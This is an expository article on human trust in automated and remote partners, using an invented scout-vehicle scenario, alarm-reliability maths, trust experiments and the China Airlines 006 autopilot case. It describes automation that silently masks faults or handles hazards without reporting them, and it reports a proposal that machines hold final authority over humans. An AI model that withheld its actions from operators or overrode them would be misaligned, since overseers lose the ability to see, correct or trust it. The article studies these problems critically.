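# Trust and Command Authority When Automated or Remote Crews Give Unexplained Orders

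## Trust, orders and authority: the basic ideas

People increasingly drive, fly, sail and fight alongside machines with no one on board and alongside remote crews, who advise or control a vehicle from a distance. The operator is the person in such a team who has to act, and who depends on signals from a partner, which may be an automated system, another vehicle or a remote crew. The operator usually has time to check those signals. The difficult cases are those in which the partner goes silent, or an order arrives without a reason, and the operator must act within seconds. Psychologists have studied trust in machines since at least the 1970s, mostly in laboratories. Armed forces and railways have much older rules about who may give orders to whom. Both the research and the rules are relevant to these cases, but they are not always consistent with each other.

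In an invented example, a two-person crew drives at night along an unfamiliar track, behind an uncrewed scout vehicle that sends back a status report every few seconds. Two more crewed vehicles follow. The scout's reports stop. Half a minute later, the message "turn left now" appears on the crew's screen. The crew will reach a fork in the track in ten seconds.

### Four questions in ten seconds

The crew has to settle four matters at once. The first is competence, or whether the scout still works, since a fault may have caused its silence and produced the order. The second is information. The scout is further ahead, and its sensors may have detected a collapsed bridge that the crew cannot see, which would explain both the order and the hurry. The third is the right to command, because the crew's standing instructions may require it to obey the scout's messages or may let it treat them as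 advice. The fourth is what the other vehicles are about to do, which the crew must guess. The two behind will probably turn if they have received the same message. If they have not, a crew that turns will break up the column and may swing across another vehicle's path.

Competence to give a good order is separate from the authority to give it. A scout with a damaged radio and perfect sensors could go silent and then send an excellent order, while an officer on the radio could have the authority to order a turn without knowing what the ground looks like. Silence is only weak evidence that the scout's competence is impaired, since a hill between two radios can cause it as easily as a wrecked computer, and it has no bearing on who may give orders.

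### What trust consists of

In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A crew would not need to trust the scout if it could see the whole track, and its trust would hardly matter if it had nothing to lose by a wrong turn. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) likewise say in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that the level of trust becomes irrelevant when the task matters little to the user.

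Trust in this sense can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the partner has done and is doing now. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it for that. In the invented case, performance would be the scout's two hundred kilometres of accurate reports, and process would be the knowledge that it stops transmitting whenever its computer restarts. Purpose matters because a scout built to find safe ground for the vehicles behind it has a good reason to send them left, while one built to map terrain may be sending them left to keep them out of its way.

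When the reports stop, the crew has no current information about the scout's performance and must rely on the other two bases and a record that may no longer apply. A crew that knew the scout only by its record then has only that record to go on. Lee and See note that trust tends to be fragile when it has a single basis and stable when it has several.

Trust between people usually rests first on performance and last on faith in the other's motives. With machines the order can reverse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automatic controller began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. They conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages. A crew on its first night with the scout bases its trust on the manual.

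Laboratory studies have consistently found reliability and competence to be the most important bases of trust, but it is less clear which basis matters most in real work. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced British rail signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time, recording what each was doing every five seconds. Software set most of the train routes without indicating which it would set next, so signallers had to judge when to step in. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions, and they reported more trust in it.

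The result deserves some caution because only 19 signallers were compared. With 19 statements and three ways of grouping people, about three differences would reach the usual threshold by chance, though nine did. The study cannot show whether understanding the software led signallers to leave it alone or whether leaving it alone made them feel that they understood it. Signalling software is also already very reliable, so differences in its performance could explain little of the variation in trust. That reliability makes the finding more relevant to the scout, though, because once a partner is good enough for routine use, operators may well differ mainly in how well they can predict its next move.

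It also matters whether the crew thinks a person or a program wrote the message. Lee and See describe an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when participants believed they were dealing with a machine. The experimenters attributed this to people feeling solely responsible for what a machine does under their supervision, but feeling that they share responsibility with a human colleague.

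### Trusting, depending and obeying

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the act of depending on a partner. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the partner shape trust, trust contributes to an intention to depend on the partner, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and time also affect this process. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have the seconds needed to switch it on.

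How much people say they trust a system can therefore conflict with how much they use it. Drnec and colleagues conclude that trust measured at a given moment does not predict what the operator will do next. They cite studies in which people reported high trust in a system but chose to work manually, and others in which people reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy.

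Self-confidence accounts for part of the gap. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a hypothesis that operators use an alarm system when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise follow their own reading of the situation. A driving study that Lee and See cite fits this hypothesis. Errors by a navigation aid reduced trust in it and use of it more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The invented crew, on an unfamiliar track at night, is like the second group and would probably turn.

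Dependence takes two forms. Compliance is acting on a partner's alarm or order. Reliance, in the strict sense, is taking no precaution because the partner is silent. Meyer drew this distinction for warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, and it has proved useful because false alarms and missed alarms affect the two differently. Many authors, including Lee and See, also use "reliance" loosely for any use of automation. The invented crew relied on the scout if it drove on at full speed through the half minute without reports, and it complies if it turns as ordered.

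Authority is the recognised right to give orders that others must follow. Unlike trust, it does not depend on what others think of the person who holds it. A soldier may obey a superior whose judgement she distrusts, and she may ignore a friend who knows the ground far better than she does, because the friend can only advise her. Institutions assign authority in advance. In the American armed forces, a person holds command only by appointment or, temporarily, by succession when the incumbent leaves office unexpectedly (NDU Press, 2017). The *Military Dictionary* defines the chain of command as the succession of commanding officers, from superior to subordinate, through which command passes. A wider term, the command chain, is useful for mixed teams of people and machines. It means the order of precedence among all those who may give instructions to a vehicle or crew.

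The limits of command authority are unclear even where the rules are old and written down. NDU Press notes that American military law limits the term "commanding officer" to commissioned officers, while the Marine Corps Manual also counts warrant officers as eligible to command. Neither rule covers a machine. On this view, the scout's message can bind the crew only if it relays an order from somebody in the chain of command, or if such a person told the crew beforehand to follow the scout's directions. The crew cannot tell from a three-word message alone whether either condition is met.

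Lee and See report a proposal that automation should have final authority over actions it must take because there is too little time for a person to act. The argument for this is that a right to overrule the machine is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it in time. The drawback is that the machine would still have final authority when its sensors are wrong.

### Too much trust and too little

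Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the partner is in the situation at hand. An operator who trusts the partner beyond its real capability is likely to misuse it, depending on it where it cannot cope. Too little trust leads to disuse, where the operator neglects help that would have been good. The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

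Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost most of the equipment's potential benefits.

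Experiments with alarm systems mostly find that people trust automation too little, even though accidents of this kind make over-trust look like the main danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that participants in most studies do too much by hand, so that person and machine together often perform worse than the machine would alone. Both patterns can occur because conditions differ. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor a system laxly when it is highly reliable, especially when nothing explains its behaviour. Lee and See add that people with several other tasks missed failures of reliable automation, whereas people whose only task was to watch it caught nearly all of them. A ship's navigation system that had served a busy crew reliably for years met all of these conditions, while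 a laboratory alarm with frequent errors meets few of them.

Calibration is also more than getting an average right. The crew might correctly believe that the scout gives good directions 95 times in 100 and still misjudge this order, because the figure comes from nights when the reports kept coming. Lee and See call the missing quality temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows the partner's capability from moment to moment. People manage this poorly because trust has inertia. In a time-series analysis that the review describes, trust after a fault changed according to a first-order differential equation, which means that it moves towards its new level at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. If T₀ is trust before the fault, T* the level at which it will settle and τ a time constant, then trust after a time t is

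T(t) = T* + (T₀ − T*) · e^(−t/τ)

The model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators used the automation. About 63% of the adjustment happens within one time constant, τ. If τ for the invented crew is several minutes, half a minute of silence will have barely lowered its trust when the order arrives.

The equation treats gains and losses in trust alike, but people may not. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modeled trust at the next step as a weighted sum of current trust and the system's current performance, plus a term for the environment. The weights change when performance drops below a threshold, so trust can fall faster than it rises. They fitted the model to data from 51 people who each supervised a simulated formation of search robots.

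Two other findings in Lee and See's review apply to partners that stop communicating. The first is that a fault's predictability matters as much as its size. A small fault with erratic effects harmed trust more than a large constant one, so a scout that always loses contact in valleys may keep its crew's confidence where one that drops out at random does not. The second is that distrust reinforces itself. An operator can check a machine that only gives advice by comparing the advice with the scene outside, but can judge a machine that takes the controls only by letting it act. An operator who has switched it off therefore learns nothing that would restore trust. Two people who start with slightly different opinions of the same machine can end up with one always using it and the other never.

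### Three ways of working together

Which of the crew's four questions is hardest depends on who or what is giving directions. In the simplest arrangement, a machine advises a person who keeps the controls. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relays a report of an American military test, held that August, in which pilots used software called an "air battle manager" in place of the ground staff who normally watch the radar and tell them where to fly. The article describes pilots both taking directions from the system and consulting it to confirm their flight path. The first is an order and the second is advice, and a pilot with an enemy aircraft approaching would need to know which applied. This arrangement shows misuse and disuse in their plainest form, along with orders that leave no time for checking and conflicts in which a machine and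 a human controller tell the same pilot to do opposite things. If the machine can also steer, the operator may lose track of which of them has the controls.

In another arrangement, a remote crew controls a vehicle or advises the people or software on board. All communication passes through a link that can fail, and the remote crew sees only what the link carries. Silence is also harder to interpret. As Williams and colleagues explain, a robot may save transmission by sending an update only when something has changed noticeably since the last one. Its silence means that all is well, but a supervisor who does not know the design may take it for a breakdown. On public roads, a police officer or firefighter may have the authority to move a vehicle but no way to reach the person who controls it.

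When several vehicles act together, the hardest question for each crew is what the others will do. Each crew has to judge the message and work out whether the others have received it and how they have judged it. Crews that would be safe if they all turned left, or all drove on, can collide if they choose differently. Mistakes are worse when the crews are armed. One crew may take a silent friend for an enemy, or mistake another's evasive turn for an attack and respond to it, and each response can then prompt a stronger one.

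## What a partner's silence tells the operator

In the invented example, the crew drove for half a minute behind a scout that had stopped reporting. How much that should have worried them depends on what the scout normally does when nothing is wrong. A simpler case is a scout that transmits only when it finds a hazard. Its crew might hear nothing for any of four reasons: there is no hazard, the scout failed to detect one, it detected one and drove round it without reporting it, or the radio link is dead and any warnings it sends never arrive.

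A crew that hears nothing from its partner can't tell whether all is well and it should drive on, or something is wrong and it should stop or slow down. Operators often treat silence as an all-clear anyway. The American fighter pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994 had heard nothing from their airborne controllers to make them stop.

### How likely an alarm is to be true, and a silence to be safe

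Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions made on noisy evidence, names four outcomes for a warning system. A hit is an alarm when there is a hazard, and a miss is silence when there is one. A false alarm is an alarm with no hazard, and a correct rejection is silence with no hazard. Suppose that 2% of the stretches of track ahead contain a hazard, that the scout reports 90% of the hazards it meets, that it wrongly reports a hazard on 2% of clear stretches, and that the link never fails. Over 10,000 stretches, the expected results are 180 hits, 20 misses, 196 false alarms and 9,604 correct rejections.

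| | Hazard present (200 stretches) | No hazard (9,800 stretches) |
|---|---|---|
| Scout reports a hazard | 180 hits | 196 false alarms |
| Scout is silent | 20 misses | 9,604 correct rejections |

The scout's manufacturer would quote the column percentages, a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. The crew needs the row percentages, because it knows only whether it has heard an alarm. The probability that an alarm is true, called the positive predictive value, is 180 out of 376 here, or 48%. The probability that silence is safe, called the negative predictive value, is 9,604 out of 9,624, or 99.8%. Although the scout finds nine hazards in ten, slightly more than half of its warnings are wrong because hazards are rare.

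Whether an alarm is true can depend more on how common hazards are than on the quality of the detector. Wiczorek and Manzey showed this in an experiment with a simulated chemical plant. In every group of participants, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and went off for 40% of sound ones, but the share of containers that were faulty varied from 5% in one group to 80% in another. The probability that an alarm was true therefore ranged from 10% to 90%.

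The designer can also choose which kind of error the scout makes more often. In Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people use unreliable aids, two quantities describe a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well it separates hazards from harmless objects, and response bias, written c, measures how readily it raises the alarm. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, then

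d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The scout above has a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of about 0.4, where a positive c means a tendency to stay silent. Engineers could keep the same sensors and make the scout more cautious by lowering c to about −0.7. It would then report 99% of hazards but also give false alarms on 16% of clear stretches. Silence would be much safer than before, with a hazard on only 2 of about 8,200 silent stretches, but only one alarm in nine would be true.

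### When the link can fail

The table assumes that the scout's warnings always get through. Suppose instead that the link is silently dead on 5% of stretches, whether or not a hazard is present. A hazard then produces silence in two ways. Either the link is dead, or the link works and the scout misses the hazard:

P(silence | hazard) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

P(silence | no hazard) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.981

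Bayes' rule turns these into the probability the crew wants. It weights each by how common its situation is, and then takes the share that belongs to hazards:

P(hazard | silence) = (0.02 × 0.145) ÷ (0.02 × 0.145 + 0.98 × 0.981) ≈ 0.003

When a partner stays silent, the chance of a hazard falls from 2% to about 0.3%, compared with 0.2% if the link were perfect. The failing link makes silence only slightly less reassuring, so a crew could reasonably drive on.

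The calculation depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the link fails no more often near a hazard than elsewhere. That is reasonable for a loose connector, and much less so for a landslide, a mine or an enemy jammer, any of which can stop the scout and endanger the vehicles behind it. Suppose that a hazard kills the link 60% of the time, while clear stretches still kill it 5% of the time. The probability of silence given a hazard rises from 0.145 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the same rule gives

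P(hazard | silence) = (0.02 × 0.64) ÷ (0.02 × 0.64 + 0.98 × 0.981) ≈ 0.013

When the scout is silent, the probability of a hazard is now 1.3%, more than four times as high as before and not far below the crew's initial 2%. The crew therefore learns almost nothing from the silence. The scout's alarms are also less trustworthy, because it never reports the hazards that destroy its link but still raises false alarms as often as before. Only 28% of alarms would be true, down from 48%.

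Whether a 1.3% chance of a hazard is too high depends on what the crew stands to lose. If slowing down causes a loss C and hitting a hazard at speed causes a loss L, slowing down is the better choice whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds C/L. At 0.3%, slowing down is justified only if the crash would be more than about 330 times as bad as the delay, and at 1.3%, more than about 76 times. Many real hazards would fall between these two ratios, so a crew that wrongly assumes the link fails at random will sometimes keep its speed when it should slow down.

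No crew will work through this arithmetic at night on a track. A crew's experience is also biased in a way that practice does not correct. A crew that has driven 200 kilometres without incident has learned how the link behaves on clear ground but almost nothing about how it behaves near a hazard.

### How people respond to alarms and to silence

In theory, operators' compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend only on how likely alarms are to be true, and their reliance (taking no precaution during silence) only on how likely silence is to be safe. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) derives this prediction from Meyer's 2004 analysis. A run of false alarms would then give the scout's crew a reason to doubt the next alarm, but no reason to slow down when the scout is quiet.

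The distinction came from an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Students judged a display in a simulated production plant with the help of an indicator that sometimes warned them. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the thing being judged. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's validity, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when the indicator was built into the display they were reading.

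People can do better when the alarm is their only information. In the chemical-plant experiment above, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave 56 participants a practice block of 100 containers with feedback, then two working blocks in which they also had to order chemicals. Participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to more than nine alarms in ten, and the others responded roughly as often as they believed the alarms to be true. Their beliefs were fairly accurate, although they underestimated the best alarms and overestimated the worst. Trust did not account for the link between belief and behaviour. Trust was lowest among participants whose alarms were true half the time and higher among those whose alarms were almost always false, perhaps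 because an alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable.

None of this settles whether false alarms also make operators trust an alarm's silence less. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that the journal *Human Factors* published in shorter form the following year. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the trials. One group worked without help and a second had a perfect alarm. In a third group, the alarm never missed a failure but went off falsely in 32 of the 80 trials. In a fourth, it never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told participants whether their alarm was perfect and, if not,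 which way it would err.

Students in the false-alarm group therefore knew that silence was completely safe. They should have been able to ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded and steer as well as the group with the perfect alarm. But they steered worse than that group, even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, and worse than the group with no alarm. Missed failures did not affect compliance. The group whose alarm often missed failures pressed the key an average of 0.37 seconds after an alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm and 1.69 seconds for the false-alarm group, whose members apparently checked the gauge before they believed the alarm. The false-alarm group was also worse than the group with no alarm at telling real failures from harmless readings.

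Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, and that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent. Their design also allows another reading, which they raise themselves. In the false-alarm group, an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start. A student who looked at the gauge during the early silence may have been sensibly preparing to check an alarm that was almost certain to come, without doubting the silence. The students' final answers also support this reading, because false alarms changed where students looked but hardly affected their answers when the alarm was rightly silent. The false-alarm group agreed with the silence in 92% of those trials, compared with 93% in the group with the perfect alarm.

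Wiczorek and colleagues asked sixty students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red cue shown beforehand meant that the digit was there and a green cue meant that it was not, so the aid was never literally silent. In two groups, the red cues were right 90% of the time and the green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. This difference had no effect on how far the red cues shifted people's answers. In both of the other groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time, while the red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The green cues made people more willing to say that the digit was absent when the red cues were 95% accurate, but had no measurable effect when the red cues were 75% accurate.

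This is stronger evidence that false alarms undermine reliance. It also counts against the simplest explanation, that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, because both kinds of cue were equally visible and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The experiment is less convincing on whether missed signals affect compliance. With only 15 people in each group, it could have failed to detect a modest effect.

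A larger experiment had a different result. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while attending to a warning system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for half of the participants and mostly misses for the other half. False alarms reduced only compliance and misses reduced only reliance, which is the pattern the theory recommends.

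The experimenters also divided participants into high-risk and low-risk groups and asked them to rate their trust in the system's performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe. Trust accounted for the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not for the effect of misses on reliance. Reliance seems to have followed the miss rate directly. Chancey (2016) reports in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the dissertation behind the article, that false alarms also affected reliance indirectly in the high-risk group, through participants' trust in how the system worked. Compliance and reliance may therefore be less independent when people have more to lose.

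Later work has not resolved the matter. In an experiment with five groups of 25, Schuler found that people adapted separately to the accuracy of alarms and the accuracy of silence. *Knowing When to Pass*, a study in which participants bet on basketball games with advice from an AI, found that a more reliable adviser made people more willing to follow its advice not to bet, but no more willing to follow its advice to bet. Dixon and colleagues, Wiczorek and colleagues, and Chancey and colleagues disagree only about whether false alarms reduce reliance. None of them found that misses reduce compliance.

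For a scout's crew, the disagreement matters most when an engineer chooses how cautious to make the scout. A setting that reports 99% of hazards makes silence far safer to rely on in theory. If Wiczorek and colleagues are right, the crew will get little of that benefit, because eight of every nine alarms will be false and the crew will learn to disregard the scout altogether. If Chancey and colleagues are right, the crew will ignore the alarms but still make good use of the silence, which may be safe on clear ground. The experiments don't cover a dead link. Every participant knew that the aid was working, so its silence could only mean that all was well or that it had missed something.

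### Strong and silent automation

Silence is most misleading when the partner has noticed a problem and is dealing with it without telling the operator. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, called such systems "strong and silent" because they have the ability and authority to act on their own but give the people beside them little sign of what they are doing.

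China Airlines Flight 006 shows how an autopilot that silently corrects for a fault can hide it as it grows. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine lost power. The stronger thrust on the left then pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel left to keep the wings level. It also held the altitude, which was possible with one engine gone only if the aircraft lost speed. As the aircraft slowed, its controls became less effective, so the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings level.

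The flight looked steady from the cockpit, and the crew were busy trying to restart the engine. The autopilot had turned the control wheel well to one side, but the crew did not act on it. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to descend by hand, its correction stopped at once. The aircraft rolled right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. They landed in San Francisco with two people seriously injured. The American accident investigators blamed the captain for losing track of his instruments while he dealt with the engine, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

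Over-reliance is a fair description, though it leaves out why relying on the autopilot seemed reasonable. Each correction made the fault more dangerous and less visible. The crew would ordinarily take a level aircraft as evidence that all was well, but the autopilot was keeping it level while nearing the limit of what it could correct. A person flying by hand would have felt the growing pull in the controls, and a human co-pilot would probably have mentioned it.

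Suppose the link never fails, but the scout drives around a third of the hazards it detects without reporting them. Of 200 hazards, it detects 180 and reports 120, leaving 80 unreported. A hazard is therefore present in 80 of the 9,684 cases where the scout is silent, or 0.8%, four times the rate for a scout that reports everything it finds. Its sensors are no worse, and a scout that avoids more hazards by itself would look better in any test of the scout alone. The added risk falls on the heavier vehicles behind it, which may not be able to take the same detour.

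Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, propose that designers build two properties into automation from the start. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process it controls. Directability means people can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. They argue that investigators too readily blame failures on human error, even though many such systems work only because people make up for uncommunicative machines.

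On Flight 006, an observable autopilot would have shown how much of its roll control it was already using and how fast that share was growing. A directable one would have let the captain begin a descent and take over the correction gradually, before he lost it all at once. The observable scout would send "obstacle, passing on the left", and the directable one would accept the reply "stop and wait". The captain needs both properties, because he has no reason to redirect an autopilot if he can't see what it is doing, and seeing that it is near its limit leaves him only an abrupt remedy if all he can do is switch it off.

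The alarm experiments show a drawback of observability. A scout that announces every detour will send many messages that require no action, and a crew may come to treat them like false alarms. Designers can reduce the problem by giving routine status messages a different place or sound from warnings, so that the crew can glance at status messages but must respond to warnings. Christoffersen and Woods propose a design principle, which does not by itself establish how much a busy crew can take in.

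### What a heartbeat changes

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows that a partner and its link are working. It lets the operator tell a quiet partner from a dead link. The scout in the original example had one, since it sent a status report every few seconds whether or not it had found anything. A robot of the kind Williams and colleagues describe transmits only when something has changed, which reduces radio traffic but leaves the operator unable to tell whether silence means that nothing has changed or that the link is dead.

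We can use the numbers from the earlier calculation to show the signal's value, assuming that the heartbeat stops exactly when the link dies and that the crew notices at once.

| What the crew receives | Chance of a hazard if the link fails at random | Chance of a hazard if hazards cut the link 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, and the scout has no heartbeat | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No warning, heartbeat present | 0.2% | 0.09% |
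| No warning, heartbeat missing | 2% | 20% |
| A warning | 48% | 28% |

If the link fails at random, a missing heartbeat gives the crew no information about the track. The chance of a hazard returns to 2%, where it stood before the scout was sent ahead, and the crew should drive as it would without a scout. If hazards also cut the link, a missing heartbeat is itself a warning. Of the 10,000 stretches, 610 would have a dead link, and 120 of those, about 20%, would have a hazard. An operator whose system sends no heartbeat can't distinguish a dead link from harmless silence, and so would estimate the risk at 1.3% for every silent stretch, which is too low for those with a dead link and slightly too high for the rest.

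This changes the reading of the original example, in which the scout's heartbeat signal stopped and the crew drove on at full speed for half a minute. That was a mistake unless the crew had good grounds to think the link was failing for a harmless reason.

Harmless causes of silence are common, and they make it weaker evidence of a hazard. If hills cut the link on 30% of hazard-free stretches and nothing else changes, a missing heartbeat raises the chance of a hazard only to about 4%, compared with 20% on open ground. A crew that knows the terrain can allow for this, but a warning light that comes on whenever the signal stops cannot, unless its designers supplied it with a map.

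A heartbeat also acts as an alarm, with false alarms and misses. Suppose the scout sends a beat every two seconds and the radio drops one in ten at random. The crew would lose about 180 of the 1,800 beats sent each hour, and an alarm on every lost beat would soon be worthless. An alarm that waits for three lost beats in a row would sound falsely only once or twice an hour, but it would take up to about six seconds to react to a real failure, more than half of the ten seconds the crew had before the fork. Real radio losses tend to come in clusters, as when a vehicle enters a valley, so the true number of false alarms would be higher.

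A heartbeat does not reveal a hazard that a working scout has missed, or one that the scout has found and is handling alone. If the radio sends the beat from its own processor, the beat will also continue after the sensors have frozen or mud has covered the camera. Suppose that hazards blind the sensors 60% of the time but do not affect the radio. The beat arrives on every stretch and the crew takes it as proof that all is well, but the chance of a hazard when the scout sends no warning is still 1.3%. A better design generates the beat from the same chain that produces the warnings, for instance by having the scout report the distance to a marker that its sensors must see, so that the beat stops when the sensors fail.

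A missing heartbeat also doesn't tell the crew what the scout will do next. The scout may stop, carry on, or turn back towards the vehicles behind it, and the crew can know which only if someone agreed a lost-link procedure in advance. Even if the heartbeat works perfectly, somebody has to notice when it stops. People monitor reliable systems poorly when they are busy with other work, so a crew may miss the loss of a signal that has arrived every two seconds all night.

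## Obeying an order that comes without a reason

The scout has been silent for half a minute when "turn left now" appears on the crew's screen with no explanation. Even if the silence means that the scout has probably broken down and its order is probably wrong, it doesn't follow that the crew should drive straight on. They also need to compare the harm that could come from obeying a wrong order with the harm that could come from ignoring a right one.

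### When a doubtful order is worth obeying

Let p be the chance that the order is right, in the sense that a crew that knew everything would obey it. Let W be the cost of obeying a wrong order and M the cost of ignoring a right one. A crew that obeys loses W whenever the order is wrong, so its average loss is (1 − p)W. A crew that ignores the order loses M whenever the order is right, so its average loss is pM. Obeying is the better choice when

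(1 − p)W < pM, that is, when p > W / (W + M)

Suppose a needless turn would leave the vehicle stuck in mud, a loss of 10, and driving onto a collapsed bridge would be a loss of 100. The crew should turn if the probability that the order is right exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. It should therefore turn even if it believes that nine such orders in ten are mistaken. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and it changes greatly with that ratio.

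| Cost of obeying a wrong order (W) | Cost of ignoring a right order (M) | Obey if the chance that the order is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |

Only one in nine (11%) of the alarms from the very cautious scout in the previous section was true. That is still just above the 9% threshold, so a crew that ignored an order to turn based on such an alarm would be making a mistake, even if it had correctly learned from experience that most of the scout's alarms were false.

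The rule assumes that the crew has only two choices, but the crew can often stop to check, and the harm done by the delay depends on the deadline. The rule also assumes that p, W and M are independent, which fails if an enemy can imitate the scout. An enemy would send the crew to the worst place available, so the possibility of a false order both lowers p and raises W. If there were an ambush at the end of the left-hand track, W might be 100 instead of 10, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

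Authority can be treated as an extra loss from refusing. If the vehicles behind have the same order and are going to turn, a crew that drives on will break up the column whether or not the order was right. If D is the loss from breaking it up, the threshold becomes (W − D)/(W + M), or about 4.5% for D = 5. When D is larger than W, the crew should obey even an order it knows to be wrong. This is one defence of strict military obedience, and it applies only where acting together matters more than acting correctly.

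### How operators judge whether an order is right

The crew has to estimate p itself. Operators mostly seem to base their estimate on the partner's track record, its role, any confidence it displays, and how well the order fits what they can see.

A track record helps only if the operator finds out which past advice was good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In one experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The model then persuaded them on the fifth question 95% of the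 time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

Like the students without feedback, a crew that obeys an order often never learns whether it was right. If the crew turns left at the fork, it never sees the bridge. It could check the scout's two hundred kilometres of accurate reports, however, because it drove over the same ground. Jones and colleagues also found that students readily accepted the model's advice from the first question, and that visible mistakes affected their trust more than repeated good advice did.

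The partner's role and displayed confidence matter most when the operator's own view is poor. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. A detection aid then gave its confidence that there was one (75%, 50% or 25%), and these figures were accurate. Half the students had read that the aid was highly advanced, and the other half that it was obsolete. This description made no difference when the images were clear, but when they were poor, students with the "advanced" aid reported more targets at the two higher confidence levels. At 50% confidence, they reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images on average, compared with 12.8 for students with the "obsolete" aid.

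Displayed confidence also made students report targets that were not there. With poor images and an aid showing 75% confidence, they did so in 81% of the images without a target, compared with 57% when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss regard this as a drawback, similar to the habit of letting a machine's cue replace one's own thinking. That is partly unfair to the students, because three out of four images at that confidence level did contain a target, so a student who could see almost nothing would do best by always reporting one. The effect of describing an aid as "advanced" is harder to defend, because that aid was no more accurate than the other.

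In an emergency, people may know little more than the role of whoever is giving the orders. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) discusses teams that form at short notice, whose members must trust one another provisionally. They base this trust on information from outside the team, such as which fire service or military branch supplied the robot, and learn little from it about the particular machine.

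Checking an order against what the operator already knows is useful when that knowledge is good. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about questions the students felt sure about. In that conversation, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure about, arguing for the truth gave the model no advantage.

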